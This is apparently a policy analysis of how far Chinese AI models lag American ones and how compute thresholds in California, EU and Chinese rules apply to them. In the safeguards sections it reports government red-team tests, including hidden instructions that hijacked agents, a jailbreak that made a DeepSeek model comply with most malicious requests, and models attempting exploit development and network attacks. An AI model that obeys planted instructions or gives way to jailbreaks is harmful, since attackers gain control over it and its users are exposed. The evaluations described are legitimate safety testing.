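| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing faults in real software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
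| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4-Pro roughly matches the American models on the first two benchmarks, which are public and which the best models have almost solved. It scores well below them on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, and on ARC-AGI-2, for which CAISI used non-public puzzles. There are two possible explanations, which may both be right. Benchmarks can't show much difference between models that all score above 90 per cent. Developers can also tune a model towards public benchmarks, deliberately or through training data that contain similar questions, which they can't do for tests they have never seen.

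CAISI combined the results using a method similar to Epoch's. On its scale, a difference of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4-Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If V4-Pro has an even chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 would solve it about 76 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

CAISI has an interest in the results. When it published its first tests of DeepSeek models in September 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used them to declare that "American AI dominates". Those tests covered R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 on 19 benchmarks, and the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. For V4-Pro, however, CAISI took precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check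 that it was running the model properly. Its choice of five equally weighted domains is still a judgement, and giving mathematics more weight would have shortened the lag.

The same disagreement arose over GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Z.ai claimed that its coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent on PortBench, against 61 for Opus 4.8, and that it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Overall it was similar to GPT-5.2, then six months old. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a particular prompt from Z.ai, which suggests that a developer's choice of settings can raise the scores it publishes.

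### Cyber abilities and safeguards

The lag seems to be shorter in cyber operations than overall. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with older closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

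UK AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where they had to carry out a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading model even when it was released. UK AISI therefore reports a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, and it thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open models.

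A British agency thus found a shorter lag than CAISI did for V4-Pro, at least on short tasks. But CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 agree with the British ones. CAISI put the model's cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The difference between four months and eight depends more on what the agencies tested than on which government did the testing.

A model can match American models in ability and still be less safe. In its September 2025 tests, CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material AI agents were working on. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on leading American models. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8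 per cent for American models.

GLM-5.2 did better. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded, and it refused most malicious cyber questions even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to work as an agent and develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. These results are a best case for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads the parameters can train the refusals away.

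UK AISI treats the lag of a few months as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without safeguards. On that view, a Chinese open-weight model that is half a year behind can still raise the risk the laws address.

Chinese companies also compete on price, so their lag matters less to the argument about competition. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A customer who does not need the best model can choose the cheaper one.

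### Kimi K3 and the gap since July 2026

Kimi K3 came closest to matching the American leaders at the time of its release. Moonshot launched it a week after GPT-5.6 Sol and five weeks after Claude Fable 5. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported that it scored 57, just behind those two, on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On a leaderboard where users compare web pages made by different models, K3 came first with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 with 1,631. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) adds that K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in a general text ranking and cost 40 per cent less.

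Some observers concluded that China had caught up. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that K3 had overturned the common belief that China lagged by six to eight months.

Most specialists who looked closely at K3 still saw a gap of several months. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, put it at three to five months, down from six to nine. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated at least four months and most likely six. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, wrote that K3 typically matched or trailed the two leading American models but noticed some brittleness. Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which makes one of those two models.

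The analysis by scaling01 shows why the estimates differ. Moonshot published results for K3 on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested long texts, cyber operations or biology. In Epoch's preliminary independent test of advanced mathematics, K3 scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

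The lag also depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Chinese developers do well, make up 58 per cent of that index. For the ECI, scaling01 used the results available shortly after launch to calculate an unofficial score of 155.5, which put K3 between two OpenAI models released 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. Trend lines fitted to all the leading models of each country gave a lag of about six months.

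These figures are based on when an American model first reached K3's level. The lag can be longer if it is instead based on when a Chinese model will reach today's best American level. Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026. By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match it in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with an uncertainty range of nine to 14 months. Lags based on public releases also leave out models that companies have not released.

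The British and American government institutes jointly tested K3's cyber abilities before Moonshot released the parameters, and found it clearly behind the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 developed no exploit that let an attacker run code of their choice, while the best American models developed one for 20 of the flaws on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes call these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what they could run.

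By November 2026 the gap seemed to have widened. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its method since July, when K3 scored 57, so the two Kimi scores are not directly comparable. Under the new method, several American companies were now ahead of every Chinese one.

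Tom's Hardware estimates that Chinese models lag American ones by up to nine months. It does not explain how it reached that figure, which partly reflects the expected effect of new restrictions. It also cites an Epoch report that found a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months. This evidence better supports a return to about seven months, the average since 2023, than a lag of nine months. K3 brought China close to parity on some measures for a few weeks.

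### From lag to compute

A lag in time also saves compute. Suppose that better methods reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of capability by a factor of k each year. A developer that reaches this level m months after the leader then needs the following share of the leader's compute:

share = k^(−m/12)

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of k = 3 each year, a follower seven months behind the leader needs 3^(−7/12), or 53 per cent, of the leader's compute to match it, even if the follower is no more skilled.

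The table gives the result for four assumed values of k, chosen to cover slow to very fast progress. The third column shows the largest American training run whose result a model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP could match seven months later. The last column shows how long it takes for abilities that required 10^26 FLOP to require only 10^25.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Share needed after seven months | Largest run that 10^26 FLOP can match after seven months | Time for a tenfold fall |
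|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 53% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 35% | 2.8 × 10^26 | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 20% | 5.0 × 10^26 | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 9% | 1.1 × 10^27 | 7 months |

It is hard to determine from pairs of models in Epoch AI's table how fast the compute needed to reach a given score is falling. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 and scored 126. Two years later, the updated DeepSeek-V3 scored 137 after training with a sixth of that compute, which implies a fall of 2.5-fold a year. V3 was much better than GPT-4, and a model that only equalled GPT-4 would have needed less compute, so the true rate must have been higher.

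Other pairs of models imply very different rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.6 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 141.8, but R1 took about an eighth of the compute and came out three months later. If that were the general pace, the compute needed for a given score would fall several thousandfold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had about the same score in August 2025 as the first R1 had in January and took slightly more compute, which would imply no progress.

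The rates disagree because two models from different companies differ not only in when they were released, but also in their developers' skill, in how much one developer learned from the other's model, and in how well the benchmarks represent each model's abilities. The compute estimates are also uncertain, especially for closed models. If V4-Pro was as capable as GPT-5, as CAISI found, and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, then the compute needed fell almost sevenfold in eight months, or about 18-fold a year. But Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and could be 31 times too high or too low, so this pair is compatible with every rate in the table.

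An American developer that reaches a new level of capability with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP has trained a frontier model under California's law, which sets the threshold at 10^26. Even at the slowest rate, with the compute required falling threefold a year, a competitor can match that model seven months later with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and fall outside the law. For a much larger American run, the result depends on the rate. Matching Grok 4, which was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, after seven months would take 2.6 × 10^26 at the threefold rate, still above the threshold, but only 4.6 × 10^25 at a 60-fold rate.

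A fixed threshold tends to cover the first developer to reach a capability and miss those that reach it later. The later developers include American companies such as OpenAI, whose gpt-oss-120b was trained with 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the European threshold, and scored slightly higher than DeepSeek's original R1. The exemption looks like an advantage for China because most of the well-known later developers are Chinese.

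A compute threshold still works for a law meant to have someone examine each new level of capability when it first appears, because the leading developer has to do so. But if the law is meant to ensure safeguards on every model above a certain level of danger, the threshold fails after a few months or years, once models trained with less compute reach that level.

### Efficient methods and longer answers

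The calculation so far assumes that followers are about as efficient as leaders were, apart from the progress everyone shares. Chinese companies may be more efficient than that. Their most visible method is the sparse mixture-of-experts design of models such as V4-Pro. DeepSeek also changed how information passes between the model's layers, to make training more stable. It adopted a training algorithm called Muon, which *DeepSeek-V4* credits with faster learning.

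Such methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, but they don't give their inventors a lasting advantage. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American companies can apply them with ten times the compute. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an Epoch AI essay on whether companies with little compute can compete, argues that these companies probably don't discover better methods faster than rivals with more compute. Testing a new method takes a lot of compute, and some improvements help more in larger training runs. Companies with plenty of compute developed the modern language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. The essay acknowledges that scarcity can force a company to try risky ideas that might save compute, while a richer one prefers proven methods for its expensive runs, but it gives this argument less weight.

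Copying a method is easier than inventing it, because a follower who knows that it works, and roughly how, avoids many failed attempts. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies produced their own within months. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI guesses that o1 took ten times as much. But a follower still needs time for its own training run, perhaps three months, and the leader keeps improving its models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the cost of research.

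A model can also make up for less training by doing more computation when it answers, which none of the laws count as training compute. DeepSeek claims that V4-Flash, which took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, performs about as well as GPT-5.2 in reasoning when it is allowed to think for longer. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot measured all of K3's results at the highest effort setting, where K3 usually writes far more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests.

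The skill of the individual company also matters. GLM-5.3 came close to the leading American models despite its small size, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) says the simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at building models. The company has been developing this line of models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else in the industry.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

American companies offer another explanation, that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models without permission. This usually involves sending a competitor's model a very large number of questions and saving the answers. In the distillation documented for V4-Pro, DeepSeek instead used its own specialist models as teachers.

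Early in 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. In September, it reported almost 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation and attributed to Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times.

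Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance. In July it told National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that the improvement came from original changes to the model's architecture. But in November a person with knowledge of the company's operations told Reuters that Moonshot had begun distilling from models by Google and Meta as data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to obtain.

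None of this evidence is conclusive. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and only they hold the records of the exchanges. The Reuters source is anonymous. Moonshot's denial does not rule out some distillation, because a company can both improve its architecture and train on a rival's outputs.

The number of exchanges at least indicates that there was enough data to matter. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1's reasoning into other models. If each of the 200 million exchanges produced only 500 tokens, the total would be 100 billion, though divided among several companies. Even all 100 billion would be only 0.3 per cent of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro. Distilled data could therefore contribute a great deal to post-training, where a model learns how to use its knowledge, but could not replace pre-training.

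How much compute distillation saves is uncertain. In the clearest experiment, DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and Epoch AI compared their pre-training compute with what ordinary models need for the same scores. The distilled models had needed several times less compute to reach their scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH, a set of competition problems. Because the saving varies so much between the two benchmarks, it isn't a reliable guide to general ability.

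Broader evidence suggests smaller compute savings from distillation. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. Its developers also used other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 per cent of the time, but the mini models do clearly worse on some benchmarks, especially those that require recalling facts.

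Distillation works less well for smaller student models. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 73 per cent on a school mathematics competition, close to R1's 80. One with 7 billion scored 56 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 29. A model trained only on a teacher's answers also misses what it could learn from its own trial and error, so a company that wants strong reasoning still needs large-scale reinforcement learning.

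The essay concludes that distillation probably narrows a tenfold difference in compute by several times but does not close it, though its author calls this a weak guess. If the guess is right, distillation alone could reduce the compute needed to train a model from 3 × 10^25 FLOP to about the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The laws would not count the compute used to train the teacher model.

Distillation may also make the gap look smaller than it is. According to *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distilled models do better on benchmarks and common tasks than on unusual ones. This could explain CAISI's finding that Chinese models do worse on tests their developers have never seen, but so could ordinary tuning towards public benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for K3's weak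 cyber results. That is plausible, because American companies block many cyber requests on their public models, so competitors have few good answers to copy.

The crackdown on distillation should eventually show how much Chinese companies depended on it. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and The Business Times cites sources who say that such measures have slowed both Moonshot and Z.ai. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index was wide by November. The American rule on foreign data centres does not explain that gap, because it took effect only on 19 November, too late to have held back models already released. But American companies had also released stronger models, and the index had changed, so the wider gap is not yet good evidence about distillation. The effect of distillation will now be harder to isolate, because the new chip rule is cutting off Chinese developers'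 access to American chips while they are also losing access to the outputs of American models.

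## Who carries the duties in practice

The objection's third premise is that the duties fall on American developers but not Chinese ones, and its fourth is that the duties cost enough to affect competition. Whether either premise is true depends on what the laws require developers to do.

### What a covered developer must do

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, calls this a "very light-touch approach". A large frontier developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. These are risks that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The bill does not specify which tests the developer must run or how low it must bring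 the risk. But the developer has to follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

Beyond disclosure, the EU requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to test it, including with organised attempts to find weaknesses and ways to misuse it, and to reduce the risks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the European Commission expects these providers to address chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

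| | California: large frontier developer | EU: provider of a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Publish and follow a framework | Evaluate the model, assess its risks and reduce them |
| Each new model | Publish its intended uses, any restrictions and a summary of the risk assessments | Give documentation to regulators and to companies that build on the model |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Record serious incidents and report them |
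| Security | Describe how the company protects unreleased parameters | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure |
| Training data | No duty under SB 53 | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A large frontier developer in California must also send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using its models internally. It must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

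For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The European maximum is 3 per cent of annual revenue for companies with €500 million or more. For smaller companies it is €15 million, which is 15 per cent of annual revenue for a company with €100 million. European fines can therefore take a larger share of revenue from a start-up than from a large group.

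### What the duties might cost

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that much of SB 53 codifies practices the major companies already claim to follow. These companies usually release each new model with a system card that describes its tests and risks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that a developer can meet the reporting duty by including the required information there. Developers can publish the report on the same day as the model, so the law imposes no waiting period. A delay could be a greater burden than the paperwork for companies whose lead over Chinese rivals is about seven months.

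Turning voluntary practice into law still constrains companies, because they can no longer drop a commitment when a competitor catches up. SB 53 softens this by letting a developer weaken its framework if it publishes and justifies the change. Brookings also reports that some venture capital investors fear indirect costs, because customers and investors may come to expect similar documents from start-ups that the law does not cover.

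Brookings does not estimate the cost of compliance, and the industry groups that complained of significant costs gave no figure when they cited DeepSeek. We can still ask how high the cost would have to be to affect competition. As a purely hypothetical example, if compliance took 20 full-time employees at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year.

| Compared with | Amount | $10 million as a share |
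|---|---|---|
| Revenue at SB 53's threshold | $500 million | 2% |
| Heim and Koessler's estimate for a final run of 10^26 FLOP | $70 million | 14% |
| OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024 | $5 billion | 0.2% |
| Z.ai's spending on R&D compute | $216 million | 4.6% |
| MiniMax's spending on R&D compute | $141 million | 7.1% |

The burden looks largest when compared with a single training run, but a company that can afford such a run spends several times as much on experiments. OpenAI would have to assign 1,000 people at this salary to the duties for the cost to equal a tenth of its 2024 spending on R&D compute. The calculation leaves out the research these employees might otherwise have done and any delay if a test finds a problem. Even so, the fourth premise looks weak for the largest American companies unless the true cost is many times the assumed one.

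The same $10 million would be a much larger share of spending at Z.ai or MiniMax. California would exempt either company from the heavier duties if its group revenue was below $500 million. The EU's presumption has no revenue test, so a Chinese start-up that passes 10^25 FLOP takes on the same heavier duties as Google. If those duties have a large fixed cost, the EU rules would favour the big American companies.

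### Developers above and below the thresholds

Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no existing model exceeds 10^26 FLOP, which conflicts with Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok 3. Brookings does not name xAI, which developed Grok 3, but does name Meta, whose largest model with a public compute estimate, Llama 3.1-405B, used only 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders can't say exactly whom the law covers, partly because its duties begin when training does, but every company Brookings names is American.

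American companies also benefit from the exemption, as OpenAI does with gpt-oss-120b. SB 53's framework and reports concern frontier models, so a company the law covers does not have to produce them for its smaller models. SB 53 does not apply to a European or American start-up that trains all its models below 10^26 FLOP, just as it does not apply to DeepSeek.

Excluding foundation models below the compute threshold was also one of the ways lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee's analysis lists DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, alongside OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though R1 does not meet the bill's own definition of one.

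Alibaba may be the best candidate for the first Chinese company with all the Californian duties. It easily meets the revenue test and lacks only a large enough model. In September 2026 it announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). One of its current models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a name that apparently gives 2.4 trillion total and 95 billion active parameters, or about 4 per cent active. At the same share, the planned models would have 200 to 400 billion active parameters:

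10^26 ÷ (6 × 400 × 10^9) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

The smaller of the planned models would need about 84 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion, so 42 trillion is feasible. Alibaba would still have to obtain the chips, and it could save compute by making a smaller share of the model's parameters active.

### Equal rules with unequal effects

Critics can still object that a neutral rule may have an unequal effect. If every company above 10^26 FLOP is American, the threshold singles out American companies as effectively as a clause naming the United States would. Discrimination law in many countries recognises this kind of argument. For example, a minimum height for police officers applies to everyone but excludes more women than men, so the employer has to show that the job requires it. By analogy, lawmakers should have to show that training compute predicts danger well enough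 to justify the unequal effect.

xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking were almost equally capable. If both companies had offered those models in California under SB 53, the law's 10^26 FLOP threshold would have required only xAI to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, even though the public would have had as much reason to want an explanation from Alibaba.

The threshold is easier to defend where the American model is clearly stronger. The leading American models are still months ahead of the Chinese ones, and their developers encounter new dangers first. But some of these models may be below 10^26 FLOP, so this argument holds only to the extent that the leading models also use the most training compute.

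Unequal duties also need not put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. Chinese companies stay below 10^26 FLOP partly because the United States restricts their access to chips. A Chinese company would probably accept the reporting duty to get the tens of thousands of advanced chips that an American rival above the threshold has.

The unequal effect is partly reversed in Europe, because the developers of V4-Pro and Kimi K3 may already have the heavier duties while xAI still has time to bring Grok 3 into compliance. The critics' argument is therefore strongest for California and New York, where the duties are also lighter than in Europe.

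### Enforcement against Chinese providers

A duty that regulators cannot enforce against Chinese companies would burden only their competitors. The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and sent its first formal requests for information late that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to companies that included developers of some of the most advanced models. The second covered copyright and training data, and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the EU's AI Office.

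dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), based on an interview with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies received binding requests. Arab 48 describes the requests to more than 30 companies as concerning safety and security, which conflicts with Mondaq's account.

The conflict matters because the duties concerning copyright and training data do not depend on passing 10^25 FLOP. If the Chinese companies received only requests about copyright and training data, the Commission was enforcing the lighter duties against them. That would refute the claim that they escape European law, but it would not show whether the Commission treats any Chinese model as a systemic-risk model, or whether DeepSeek or Moonshot has notified the Commission about V4-Pro or K3.

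A request is an early step and does not mean the company has broken the law. Each request includes a deadline and a warning of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model. In October, it was still reviewing the replies.

Companies can also show compliance by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant for providers of systemic-risk models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. X, the social media company linked to xAI, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Neither Soares nor Arab 48 mentions a Chinese signatory, but both give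 examples rather than the full list. Not signing is also weak evidence of evasion, since Meta has the same duties as the companies that signed.

Enforcement will be harder if a Chinese company ignores the Commission. The maximum fine depends on worldwide turnover, but the Commission can collect it more easily from a company with offices, customers or bank accounts in Europe. Alibaba would have more to lose than a start-up that only uploads model parameters. The Commission can demand corrective steps, but it cannot retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded. How it responds to the first unsatisfactory reply from a Chinese company will be better evidence of how it enforces the duties than the requests it sends.

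California has had no comparable test, because no Chinese developer is known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's prediction that Chinese companies would ignore state law is plausible for companies without American business, but nobody can check it yet.

### Chinese models on American cloud services

Many customers use Chinese models through American companies. Microsoft was early to offer R1, and The Straits Times reports that Z.ai offers its models on Amazon Web Services. These hosts have assets within reach of American and European regulators, but the laws discussed here usually don't hold them responsible for the model.

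In the EU, Z.ai would presumably be responsible for a model that Amazon hosts unchanged, just as it would for one it uploaded to another company's repository. Under the Commission's rules, Amazon could become the provider if it did extensive further training on the model, or if Z.ai had excluded the model's use in the EU.

Under SB 53, a cloud company does not become a frontier developer by hosting someone else's model, because the definition depends on training one. The law is less clear about a cloud company that is already a frontier developer through its own models. It requires frontier developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and defines deploying as making the model available to others. The summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not limit this duty to models the company trained itself. If Microsoft were a frontier developer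 and hosted a future Chinese model above 10^26 FLOP, California could argue that Microsoft owed a report on it. Microsoft could answer that the law's other main duty, the framework, covers only the developer's own models, and that the report should too.

All Chinese models available now are below the threshold in California's SB 53, so nobody has duties under that law for them. This is true even when an American company sells access to one of them, such as K3, in California.

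### The rules Chinese developers face at home

Chinese developers have duties in China that their American competitors do not have at home. Brookings lists algorithm registration, content moderation and security assessments for models that could mobilise public opinion. By this description, the assessment depends on a model's possible influence, so a developer cannot avoid it just by using less compute. Brookings considers the Chinese approach more prescriptive and centralised than California's, with more emphasis on state control.

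China's National Development and Reform Commission said in early November 2026 that it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries also proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI. Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, a Beijing law firm's guide to the proposal, counts six that the ministries want to prohibit and 17 that would require a licence. The restrictions cover the core technology of large models, including their parameters, source code and training methods, if the model meets any one of three tests:

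- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the world's top ten in certain public evaluations at the time of export.

A separate restriction applies to models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator broadly defines as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if leaked. Greenberg Traurig's *China's Proposed Biopharma And AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) and the Beijing firm both treat the data and size tests as separate, so a model could need a licence under either. The Straits Times instead describes the size test as applying only to models trained on important data.

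The restriction on important data does not apply to a model if such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent of its training data, the developer takes safety measures, the data have not substantially improved the developer's core technology in the field concerned, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers. If the share is measured in tokens, V4-Pro could have included up to 33 billion tokens of important data under this limit. A second exception covers important data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The ministries propose an export ban on models that are trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, and then used to provide services. These data rules apply whatever the model's size, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), an article by 玉渊谭天, a Chinese state-media account.

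The 10^26 figure also appears in SB 53 and Biden's executive order, and China's commerce ministry said it referred to international practice when drafting the proposal. No known Chinese model meets that test, but according to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, four had more than 2 trillion parameters in October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. The Chinese draft therefore uses size to cover models that California's compute threshold leaves out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, meets neither the compute test nor the parameter test and would be covered only through its ranking or its training data.

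The top-ten test is the least predictable. The draft does not specify whose rankings count, and ChinaTalk points out that published rankings often disagree. The criteria include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety and training efficiency. A model could qualify by excelling in one of them, so a weaker model could qualify by having many users.

### What the draft means for open models

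The draft treats the same restricted model differently depending on how foreign users get it. The table is based on Greenberg Traurig's summary of the commerce ministry's explanation.

| How foreign users get the model | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a software interface (API) | No licence |
| As a lightweight version on their own devices | No licence, but "lightweight" has no definition yet |
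| From the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| By receiving the parameters or source code | Licence |
| By downloading a newly released open-weight model | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |
| By downloading parameters that were already public | No licence |

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by a Chinese business news service, confirms that the draft exempts models already released openly and offers automatic licences for later open releases. Because the exemption covers only what is already public, it applies to K3's public parameters but not to its unpublished training code.

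Future models eligible for automatic licensing will still need a licence to be exported. The commerce ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that these exports would basically go ahead as soon as the developer reported them, but the ministries have not yet published the procedure. Technology on the prohibited list, including models trained on core data, is not eligible for automatic licensing.

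Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of any technology on the draft list abroad, license it for use there or give a foreign entity control of it. The ministries can add other cases. 玉渊谭天, a state-media account, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty and then released models openly and licensed them abroad. If so, registration has not stopped open releases, though state media have a reason to present the rules as harmless. The public consultation ended in mid-November, but on 20 November Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an American law firm's analysis, still described the scope of the controls and the registration duty as unsettled.

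Chinese companies have started to change their releases. Ding and Anderson report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber abilities, and that Alibaba presented its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the parameters. The draft would ban exports of certain AI tools for generating malicious code, so the companies have a clear reason to remove such abilities. But the timing does not prove that the draft caused the changes. The security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, and Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons to keep its parameters private.

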